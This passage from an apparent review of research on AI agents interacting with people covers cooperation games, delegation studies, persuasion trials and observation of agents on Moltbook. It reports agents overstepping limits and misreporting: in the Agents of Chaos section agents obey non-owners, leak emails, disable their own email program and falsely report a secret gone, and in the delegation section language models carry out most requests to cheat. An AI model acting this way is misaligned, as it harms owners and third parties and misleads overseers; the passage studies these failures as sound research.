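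Researchers can combine the two designs if they can save a world and restart it, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents. They might save the mixed town on day 3, then run 20 copies unchanged and another 20 with a Claude agent in place of the most violent Gemini agent. The news and weather would have to be the same in every copy. If the other nine agents committed fewer crimes in the second group, the researchers would have direct evidence that one agent's behaviour spreads to the rest. The result would apply only to towns with that three-day history, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with towns saved from several different runs.

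## Laboratory games between people and agents

The experiments with simulated towns and shared codebases involved only agents. In ordinary use, agents also have to deal with people, who may behave differently once they know their partner is a machine. Researchers study this by having people and agents play games together, usually for real money.

### Separating the partner from the label

If people cooperate less with an AI agent than with another person, the agent may have played in a way that discouraged them, or they may cooperate less with anything called an AI. To separate these explanations, a researcher can vary whether the partner is a person or an AI and, independently, whether participants are told it is a person or an AI. The invented figures below show how often participants cooperate in each of the four groups.

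| | Told "a person" | Told "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a person | 50% | 40% |
| Partner is an AI | 58% | 48% |

The label is the same within each column, so the eight-point difference comes from how the partner behaves, with the AI better at getting people to cooperate. The partner is the same within each row, so the ten-point difference comes from the label. If researchers told all participants the truth about their partners, they would have only the 50 and 48 per cent groups. They might then conclude that people treat agents and people almost alike, when two sizeable effects had nearly cancelled out.

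The effects need not be additive. If the bottom-right figure were 38 per cent, the label would lower the figure by 20 points for an AI but only 10 for a person. This could happen if stilted messages kept reminding participants that their partner was a machine.

The separation is clearest in the first round, before the players have reacted to each other. When two people play, each also has a label for the other, so the researcher has to track what both believed.

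### Cheap talk and the cost of disclosure

The early experiments used learning algorithms, not language models. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of a 2018 journal article, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The best, S++, did well with other algorithms but didn't consistently establish cooperation with people. The researchers suspected that it needed cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

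S++ computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs. It chooses among those that could reach its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. The researchers' new version, S#, gives priority to those that also fit its partner's latest proposal. It then sends messages, built from preset phrases, that state what it actually plans to do.

In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each other or with S#. The screen hid who the partner was, so a human or machine label could not affect play. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S#. Pairs of S# programs cooperated even more, because people sometimes broke their promises or defected after cooperation was established. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, but this is less impressive than it sounds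 because people could send only the same preset phrases as S#.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, tested all four combinations of actual partner (person or bot) and stated partner. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or with the bot S++, which sent no messages. About half of the participants were given false information about their partner. Across both labels, participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with people. Calling the partner a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage. By the end, bots identified as bots did about as well as people identified as people, but only because cooperation between people had declined.

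Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute this drop to prejudice that people already held, but their data from the opening rounds support a slightly different account. The label had no statistically detectable effect in round 1, but it did in rounds 2 and 3, even after the researchers allowed for the partner's earlier moves. People seem to have responded less favourably to the same moves when they thought a bot had made them. The bots' aspiration levels also fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, which made the bots less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Some of the ten-point drop may therefore come from the bots' reaction to the people.

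The researchers tried to remove this disadvantage by telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they are more willing to take advantage of them. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation* by asking participants what they expected and recording what they did. Each participant played one game once, with either a person or an AI agent.

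In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player. In chicken, a player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but both do worst if both defect. The last two columns show how many participants expected their partner to cooperate.

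| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected it of a person | Expected it of an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants had similar expectations of people and AI agents in every game, so distrust does not explain the results. The largest gap was among second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated and could gain 30 points by betraying it. In the stag hunt, where players earn fewer points by betraying a cooperative partner, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people weren't merely trying to outscore the AI agent.

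The trust result is very strong. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test for a difference in only one direction, and both results would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold with ordinary two-sided tests.

What participants thought happened to the agent's points also matters. Keeping 100 points instead of sharing 140 makes a human partner poorer, but it harms no one if nobody receives the agent's share. A researcher could pay the agent's earnings to a real person and tell participants so. If the gap between how participants treated people and agents then closed, they would have been responding to the absence of a victim, and the finding would be weak evidence about how people treat agents that act on someone's behalf.

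The effect also depends on the population. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gave 600 people in Japan translated versions of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared the results with those of the American participants. The Japanese participants cooperated with agents and people at similar rates and felt similarly about exploiting either, whereas the Americans felt bad only about exploiting people. The researchers had predicted that the Japanese participants would exploit AI agents too, though perhaps less than the Americans did.

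### Bots in a group with a shared goal

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) used a game in which everyone gains from the same outcome, so nobody has a reason to exploit a partner. Twenty players on a network each chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded if it reached a state within five minutes where no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours and earned more if the group finished quickly.

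A group can get stuck even when every member chooses sensibly. For example, four players in a row might each have to choose red or green without matching a neighbour. If they choose red, green, green, red, the middle two clash, and either one who switches will clash with their other neighbour. If the fourth player then switches to green for no reason, this adds a second clash, but the third player can now remove both by switching to red.

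The researchers replaced three of the 20 players with bots that normally chose the colour with the fewest clashes but picked at random 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the time. They placed the bots at the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones. In all, 4,000 people took part in 230 groups. Bots with 10 per cent randomness in central positions cut the median time from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds. Bots that never acted at random prolonged the deadlocks, while those with 30 per cent randomness created too many new clashes.

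The result for the best bots is less certain than the size of the improvement suggests. The p-value was 0.015, but the researchers compared nine kinds of bot with the all-human groups, and the best of nine will often look good by chance. In a further analysis, the bots helped most on networks with few solutions, which fits the proposed mechanism.

Players in the main experiment did not know about the bots, but a follow-up with 340 people who did know found similar benefits. For a cooperation game run by the same researchers, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports that bots that changed which people were connected to each other increased cooperation even when players knew they were bots.

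### Which results hold with language models

Unlike S#, language models can discuss a game in ordinary sentences. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 students play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance after each round that the game would continue. Most of the students knowingly played against GPT-5.2.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
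|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 83.2% |
| Another student, chat before every round | 54 | 69.0% |

Cheap talk also increased cooperation when students played with a language model. Chat before the first round raised the students' own cooperation rate from 49 to 84 per cent. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round, with or without chat, so the change in that round came from the students.

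Anwar and Georgalos also found no sign of a "machine penalty", the tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people. Students cooperated about eight points more with GPT-5.2 than with one another. This comparison is less secure because the partner and the label changed together, so the experiment covers only the two cells of the two-by-two table in which the label was true. The pairs of students also had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120, and they played in Birmingham, while the students who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster. The no-chat sessions were in Birmingham too, but a difference between the two student populations is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat.

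Cooperating with GPT-5.2 was also in the students' own interest. They earned 30 points a round when both players cooperated, 17 when both defected and 37 for defecting against a cooperator. GPT-5.2 mostly played like tit for tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, always cooperating earns 150 points over an average game of five rounds, compared with 105 for always defecting.

Exploitation reappears when a partner cannot retaliate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,152 participants, who played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and exchanged messages with a new partner in each round. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Cooperative agents always cooperated, selfish agents mostly defected, and fair agents usually cooperated but gave slightly more weight to their own interest. When participants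 knew whether their partner was a person or an agent, only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as people did. The cooperative agents got about half a standard deviation less, which resembles the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in the United States.

Wang and colleagues observe that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This does not show that breaking promises increases cooperation, because the personas probably differed in other ways, such as what they wrote, and the pattern may only reflect the success of the fair persona. A test would have to give otherwise identical agents different rates of promise-breaking. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling people what their partner was, the main results were the same, which suggests that the agents' behaviour mattered more than the label in this game.

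### Working with unfamiliar people

An agent can be willing to cooperate and still be a poor partner. Many game-playing systems learn through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. This works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only improve it.

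Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. In the stag hunt described at the start, an agent trained with a copy of itself may learn to always hunt the stag, earning 4 points each time. If it then meets someone who hunts hares, it earns nothing, when hunting hares too would have earned it 1 point.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2019) tested agents in a simplified version of the kitchen game Overcooked, in which both players share one score. Agents trained by self-play did very well with each other but much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner who moved exactly as they did. The researchers then recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent alongside that model. The new agent generally worked better with people than the self-play agents did.

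Recording people is slow and has to be repeated for each new game. DJ Strouse and colleagues avoided it in 2021, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, with a method called fictitious co-play:

1. They trained several self-play agents from different random starting points, so that each developed its own habits.
2. They saved copies of each agent from early, middle and late in its training, which gave them unskilled partners as well as expert ones.
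3. They trained a final agent to work with all of these copies.

If some partners pass on the left and others on the right, the final agent has to watch which way its partner is going. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained by ordinary self-play, and preferred it. The method depends on the saved partners covering people's actual habits, which only a test with people can establish.

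In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs played 50 rounds of a communication game, taking turns as the director, who gives a description, and the matcher, who works out what it refers to. Pairs of people formed conventions, and so did pairs of GPT-5 agents, but pairs of one person and one agent did not, even though language models learn from human writing. Success between copies of a model was again a poor predictor of success with people. Of the 168 participants, 59 did not finish, some because they or their partner disconnected. If people gave up more often on frustrating partners, the remaining pairs would make coordination look easier than it was.

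### Delegating a chance to cheat

An agent can also act on a person's behalf instead of playing against them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating to a machine makes people less honest. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so an honest report earned 35 cents on average and reporting all sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways.

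| Method of reporting | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how, for example by turning a dial towards profit instead of writing "if the roll is 1, report 6".

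The figure for the dial probably overstates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who chose at random would appear honest 14 per cent of the time. Participants may also have treated the middle settings as a reasonable compromise. The main results still held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories.

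In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human helpers and language models. There was no evidence that they asked the models to cheat more often than they asked the humans, but the models complied more often. Across the die task and a second task about declaring income for tax, human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

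People might have phrased their requests differently for machines, so Köbis and colleagues used another two-by-two design, in which people and machines also received the instructions written for the other group. Language models still complied with requests written for people, and many people still refused requests written for machines, so the wording does not explain the gap in compliance.

The researchers then added warnings against dishonesty. The most effective one explicitly prohibited misreporting and came at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did less, which is a problem for developers because they cannot write a separate prohibition for every task. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may comply at different rates. The findings about people's use of the dial and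 the examples do not depend on the model.

Delegation can also have good effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, from 2022, reports that delegating to agents led to more prosocial behavior in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. This is compatible with the finding of bad effects, since delegation to an agent may weaken a person's sense of having lied while also helping a group stick to a plan.

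### Stakes, deception and changing expectations

The sums in these experiments are mostly small. In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, a participant who betrayed the partner gained 60 cents, and in the die task a dishonest participant gained about 25 cents. Anwar and Georgalos paid more, an average of £14.89, but that is still far less than is at stake in a salary negotiation. When hundreds of dollars are at stake, people may behave more selfishly, or they may take more care over their reputation.

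Two of the four cells in the central design require the researcher to lie, by calling a person an AI or an AI a person. Psychologists often permit such deception if they explain it afterwards. Experimental economists generally prohibit it, because participants who expect lies stop believing instructions. Such distrust can also shrink the measured effect. If a quarter of participants ignore the label, a real difference of 12 points will appear as 9. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the end what they thought their partner was.

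Researchers can estimate the effects of the partner's label and behaviour without lying. For the label, they can use an AI agent whose choices follow the human pattern, as Karpus and colleagues did, and describe every partner truthfully. For behaviour, they can tell everyone that the partner may be a person or an AI, as Akata and colleagues did when people played GPT-4. Withholding the label can still involve some pretence. In the experiment on conventions with GPT-5, participants with an AI partner waited for a random time, as if the software were looking for another person.

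People who deploy agents also have to consider whether deception is acceptable. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might accept undisclosed bots if cooperation improved enough. They add that nobody can consent case by case, because asking permission reveals that the partner is a bot, so people would have to agree on a policy in advance.

A label effect depends on what people imagine an AI to be, which changes over time. In 2019 "a bot" probably suggested a program following fixed rules, whereas many participants in 2026 have used a chatbot. *When Trust Collides* (2025) describes an experiment that tested these two ideas of AI separately. Participants played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, introduced as a person, a rule-based AI and a language model, though a language model played all three. The order was random, which matters because experience with one opponent could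 affect how a participant treated the next.

Repeating the same experiment every few years would show how reactions to AI agents change. The instructions from the 2021 trust game would suit this because the researchers have already reused them in Japan, and the game records players' expectations separately from their choices. Suppose second players in a new American sample cooperated with AI agents 60 per cent of the time instead of 34, while their expectations stayed near 83 per cent. That would mean Americans had become less willing to exploit machines but trusted them no more than before.

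## Field trials and live tests with people

In a field trial, people and agents do real work, such as writing advertisements or raising money, instead of playing a game. Researchers measure results that someone outside the experiment would care about. In a live test, researchers give agents working tools and let people interact with the agents however they like.

### Assigning people and groups

A field trial assigns participants to conditions at random, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. The main outcome should be measured outside the conversation. Participants who enjoyed working with an agent may overrate what it produced, so clicks, donations or strangers' ratings are better evidence than the participants' own opinions.

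Random assignment does not prevent interference, in which one participant's treatment affects another's result. Suppose ten salespeople compete for the same 100 customers, and their company gives AI agents to five of them at random. If those five win 12 customers each and the others win 8 each, the trial shows a 50 per cent advantage. But the company still has only 100 customers, so giving everyone an agent might gain it nothing. It could avoid the problem by randomly assigning agents to whole branches that serve different towns, rather than to individual salespeople.

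When members of a group are meant to influence each other, the researcher has to vary the treatment between groups. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, the shape-description experiment, assigned 127 people to eight conditions that differed in the share of agents, their traits or the capability of their model. The published shares imply 24 players per condition, counting the agents. The 24 people in the all-human condition are not 24 separate tests, because they influence each other, as agents that share a simulated town do. The researchers enrolled only people who could identify the aim as gradually reaching a shared description, which may have made agreement more likely in every condition.

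### Teams that made advertisements

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned people in the United States to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The analysis covers 2,234 people. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a real think tank's annual report. The agent saw the same screen as its partner and could chat, edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit ads. After the task, participants learned whether their partner was a person or an agent. The software, Pairit, recorded every message and edit. *Pairit* (2026) describes how researchers can use it to combine any number of people and agents in one session.

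People working with an agent each submitted about 5.8 ads, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 submitted by each person in a human pair. This comparison favours the agent because it divides a human pair's output between two people. Each human pair submitted about 7.6 ads, more than a person and an agent together. Human pairs also had to agree before submitting, whereas a person with an agent could submit alone. Nobody in the trial worked without a partner, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, so the trial cannot show whether the agent sped people up or a human partner slowed them down.

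People with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages, and more of those messages were about the task. They made 73 per cent fewer edits and left 58 per cent of the writing to their partner, compared with an average of 50 per cent (by definition) in human pairs. Among these teams, the ones that kept their messages to the task made better ads. Ju and Aral write in their abstract that this style "produced" the better ads, but they later acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. People who were already good at using AI may have written more direct messages and also made better ads. Instructing a random half of participants to keep to the task would test the claim.

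A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads from human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and raters were about equally likely to say they would click. The texts from human-AI teams also resembled one another more, as might be expected when one model helped write them all.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times. To limit interference, the researchers divided the ads into 400 campaigns, each of which targeted its own ZIP codes. Within a campaign, X's software decided which users saw which ad, so the click rates reflect both the ad and the audience the software chose for it.

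Ads from the two kinds of team drew clicks at similar rates. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of an AI partner runs from about 6 per cent fewer clicks to 4 per cent more. Ads with better text got more clicks, and Ju and Aral calculate that the human-AI teams' advantage in text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. The trial was too small to detect such a gain directly. The calculation assumes that better text caused the extra clicks, but the researchers did not vary text quality at random.

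### Giving the agent a personality

The 1,258 human-AI teams also took part in a second experiment. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, prompted each agent to show a high or low level of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A program set each level independently, which gave 32 possible personalities. The human partners filled in a short questionnaire about the same traits.

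The researchers assigned the agents' traits, so they can conclude that prompting an agent to be conscientious lowered the quality of the text and prompting it to be extraverted raised it. They measured people's traits but did not assign them, so although more open people produced better text, that could be due to education or anything else that goes with openness.

The effect of an agent's personality depended on its human partner's personality. Pairing extraverted people with conscientious agents had the largest effect, lowering the quality of their ads by 0.39 standard deviations. That estimate compares people at opposite ends of the extraversion scale, so the difference between two typical people would be smaller. The prompts changed the agents' wording by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations, which makes such a large effect on the ads hard to explain. After correction for the number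 of tests, pairing had no statistically significant effect on people's own ratings of the teamwork.

Despite the paper's title, the three largest pairing effects were all harmful. These effects followed no simple rule about similar or opposite personalities, and Ju and Aral accept that nobody could have fully predicted them. They estimate that avoiding the worst pairing would improve click rates by about 2.7 per cent. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the pairing's effect on overall quality by the relationship between text quality and clicks, although overall quality and text quality are different measures. Before matching agents to users, a developer should test the best and worst pairings again with new people.

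### Persuasion against skilled opponents

An agent can also change the views of the person it talks to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated it again. A program randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

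| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

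The choice of opponents makes this a demanding test. Online workers may be poor persuaders or may not try hard, so beating them would show little. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, received pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. (That row's lead uses only the AI conversations from the same study.)

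To find out why the AI did better, the researchers made it write at about the debaters' length and speed. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. With this restriction, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on length or speed, but the restriction changed both together. Testing long, slow replies and short, fast ones would separate their effects.

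Some rules of the experiment held people back. Nobody could paste text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues had to ban pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conditions, but a campaign worker who could paste prepared answers would be faster.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence, with an interval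 from 11.3 to 18.1, is more reliable. Outside the experiment, people might be less generous with their own money, and canvassers might do better face to face.

The effects mostly faded. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their opinions again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would last longer.

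### Claims about the agent and claims about its audience

Restricting the AI's replies tested whether the agent persuades by supplying so much information so quickly. Other hypotheses are about the audience, including who changes their mind and what they notice. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those who began relatively in favour. This gap doesn't show that opponents are more open to persuasion by AI, because the researchers could not assign people their opinions and those who already agreed had less room to move.

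Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. To test whether a warning would help, a researcher could show everyone the same messages and warn a random half that some claims may be false. Since the messages would not vary, any difference between the two halves would come from the warning's effect on the audience.

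The two kinds of result can also become outdated for different reasons. A new model may supply information differently, and people may become more sceptical of long replies even if the models stay the same.

### Agents of Chaos

These trials measured outcomes chosen in advance, while Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that nobody had thought to measure in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that provides memory, scheduled tasks and messaging. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an owner, and access to email and a chat server. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents and also tried to break them.

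Many failures involved authority and privacy. Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave such a person a list of 124 emails. Another agent refused to reveal a sensitive personal detail in one context but disclosed it in another. Agents also took disproportionate actions. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and then reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still read the email on the provider's website. Another kind of failure was giving in to social pressure. After an agent published researchers' names without permission, one researcher's complaints led it to make larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server.

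The agents also behaved safely in several cases. They refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly. Two agents rejected a message from someone impersonating their owner, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents' reasoning was weak. The agents checked the owner's identity by sending a question to the chat account that the impersonator claimed had been stolen.

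The researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. Some of the failures might not occur in a more careful installation, but they are relevant to anyone who connects an agent to a shared chat server without reading that advice.

These case studies, like the single runs of Emergence World, can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. The researchers could change their approach freely and keep going until an agent failed, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. If attempts are independent, an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts, and one that fails 10 per cent of the time has the same chance in about 30. Researchers who kept trying would therefore probably get a case study from either agent.

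Cases in which an agent behaved safely have the same limitation. One agent refused more than 14 variations of an attack, but an agent that gave in one time in ten would still refuse 14 in a row about 23 per cent of the time. When a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied, so a report on either agent alone would have been misleading about the model.

The two agents later discussed the requests, and the one that had refused warned the other. The second agent said it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of this in its memory files. A researcher could test the effect of the warning by running many fresh copies of the second agent, warning a random half of them, and sending them all the same fixed set of requests a day later. Counting every response would also give a failure rate.

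### Consent and people outside the experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did not know whether they were talking to a person, but they had agreed to take part in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich had earlier tested AI persuasion without participants' consent. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots made over a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

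The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project. It called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to a university spokesperson in 404 Media's follow-up, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval, though the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers decided not to publish their results. VICE's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the committee planned stricter oversight of studies in online communities.

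Hackenburg and colleagues' trials show that researchers can compare AI and human persuaders with participants' consent. The usual defence of secrecy is that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, and this is a real limitation of those trials, whose participants were paid volunteers. But the Zurich researchers' secret experiment was a poor way to get clean evidence. They reviewed the comments before posting them, so they were not testing an AI acting alone, and anyone reading a public thread could have been affected by a comment meant for someone else.

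Researchers cannot always get consent from everyone a field trial affects, and the risk to people who have not consented is as important as their number. Neither the X users who saw Ju and Aral's ads nor the Reddit users had agreed to take part in research. The X users saw ordinary advertising for a real report, while the Reddit users were discussing their own opinions, sometimes with bots that claimed a history of trauma.

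*Agents of Chaos* showed in 2026 that agents with live tools can also reach outsiders whom the researchers never meant to involve. The agent that disabled its email program later described the episode on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Another agent there accused it of stealing a password, and people outside the laboratory told the researchers about the accusation. Researchers can reduce this risk by blocking outside channels or requiring a person to approve each message that leaves the test. But an agent whose messages are filtered by a person may appear safer than it would be alone. Recording each message before the person reviews it would show what the agent tried to send.

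## Observation of agents in use

Researchers can also study agents that other people already use. These agents serve their owners' purposes, run on a mixture of models and meet one another without a researcher arranging it. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that agents on one social network also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools.

Researchers who observe agents in use give up control over the conditions. Suppose agents that join a forum send more spam than agents that don't. The forum may have changed their behaviour, or people who wanted to send spam may have enrolled them. An experimenter could find out which by enrolling agents at random, but an observer has no randomly assigned comparison group and usually can't read the agents' prompts either.

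### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, the network where one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* described disabling its email, opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. Moltbook has claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage. When the total was 1.5 million, the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026).

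Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from Moltbook's first fourteen days, but this included only 11.6 per cent of all comments. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) aimed to collect 10,000 posts but obtained 3,050 because Moltbook limits automated access.

In the first days, about 17 per cent of posts and comments used the phrase "my human" or similar language about owners, and 10 per cent mentioned consciousness. Agents also discussed technical problems, promoted cryptocurrencies and joined a mock religion about crustaceans. The share of promotional posts rose from 20 to 28 per cent after an outage at the end of January. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites earlier work in which 18.4 per cent of posts contained language urging readers to act, and the top tenth of posts received almost 97 per cent of upvotes.

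Conversations were shallow, with almost 94 per cent of comments replying to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only 1.09 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human social networks.

That gap is probably too large. If Li had collected a random 11.6 per cent of comment threads, and each agent in a pair had commented once on the other's post, most returned comments would be missing and the true rate would be about 9 per cent. The actual correction is harder to calculate, because Li collected every comment until 5 February and only a selection afterwards. Also, 39 per cent of the comments had no author's name. Four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in Li's initial collection, almost all on a single day, and spam that nobody answers lowers the overall rate.

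The human figure comes from other kinds of networks, so a similar human forum would be a fairer comparison. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) calls the lack of such a baseline its most important gap and suggests applying the same analysis to Reddit's machine-learning forum. *Exploring Agent Interactions* considers comparisons with human networks "not very useful" because agents have different motivations. That is a fair reason to study agents without comparing them to people, but anyone who claims that agents interact differently from people needs the comparison.

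### Telling agents' posts from people's

Most of these agents use OpenClaw, a scaffold that wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more on Moltbook, and lets it decide whether to post. Li reasoned that regular posting comes from this schedule, while irregular posting suggests that a person told the agent to post. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same average but give 1.5.

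Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were ambiguous.

*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting can prove automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove a human author. An agent may post irregularly because it responds to a mention, runs out of tokens or chooses not to post. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability *q* each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *q*) on average over a long record. An agent that posts at half of its checks therefore scores 0.71 without any human involvement, and only agents that post at more than three-quarters of their checks would score below 0.5 and count as autonomous.

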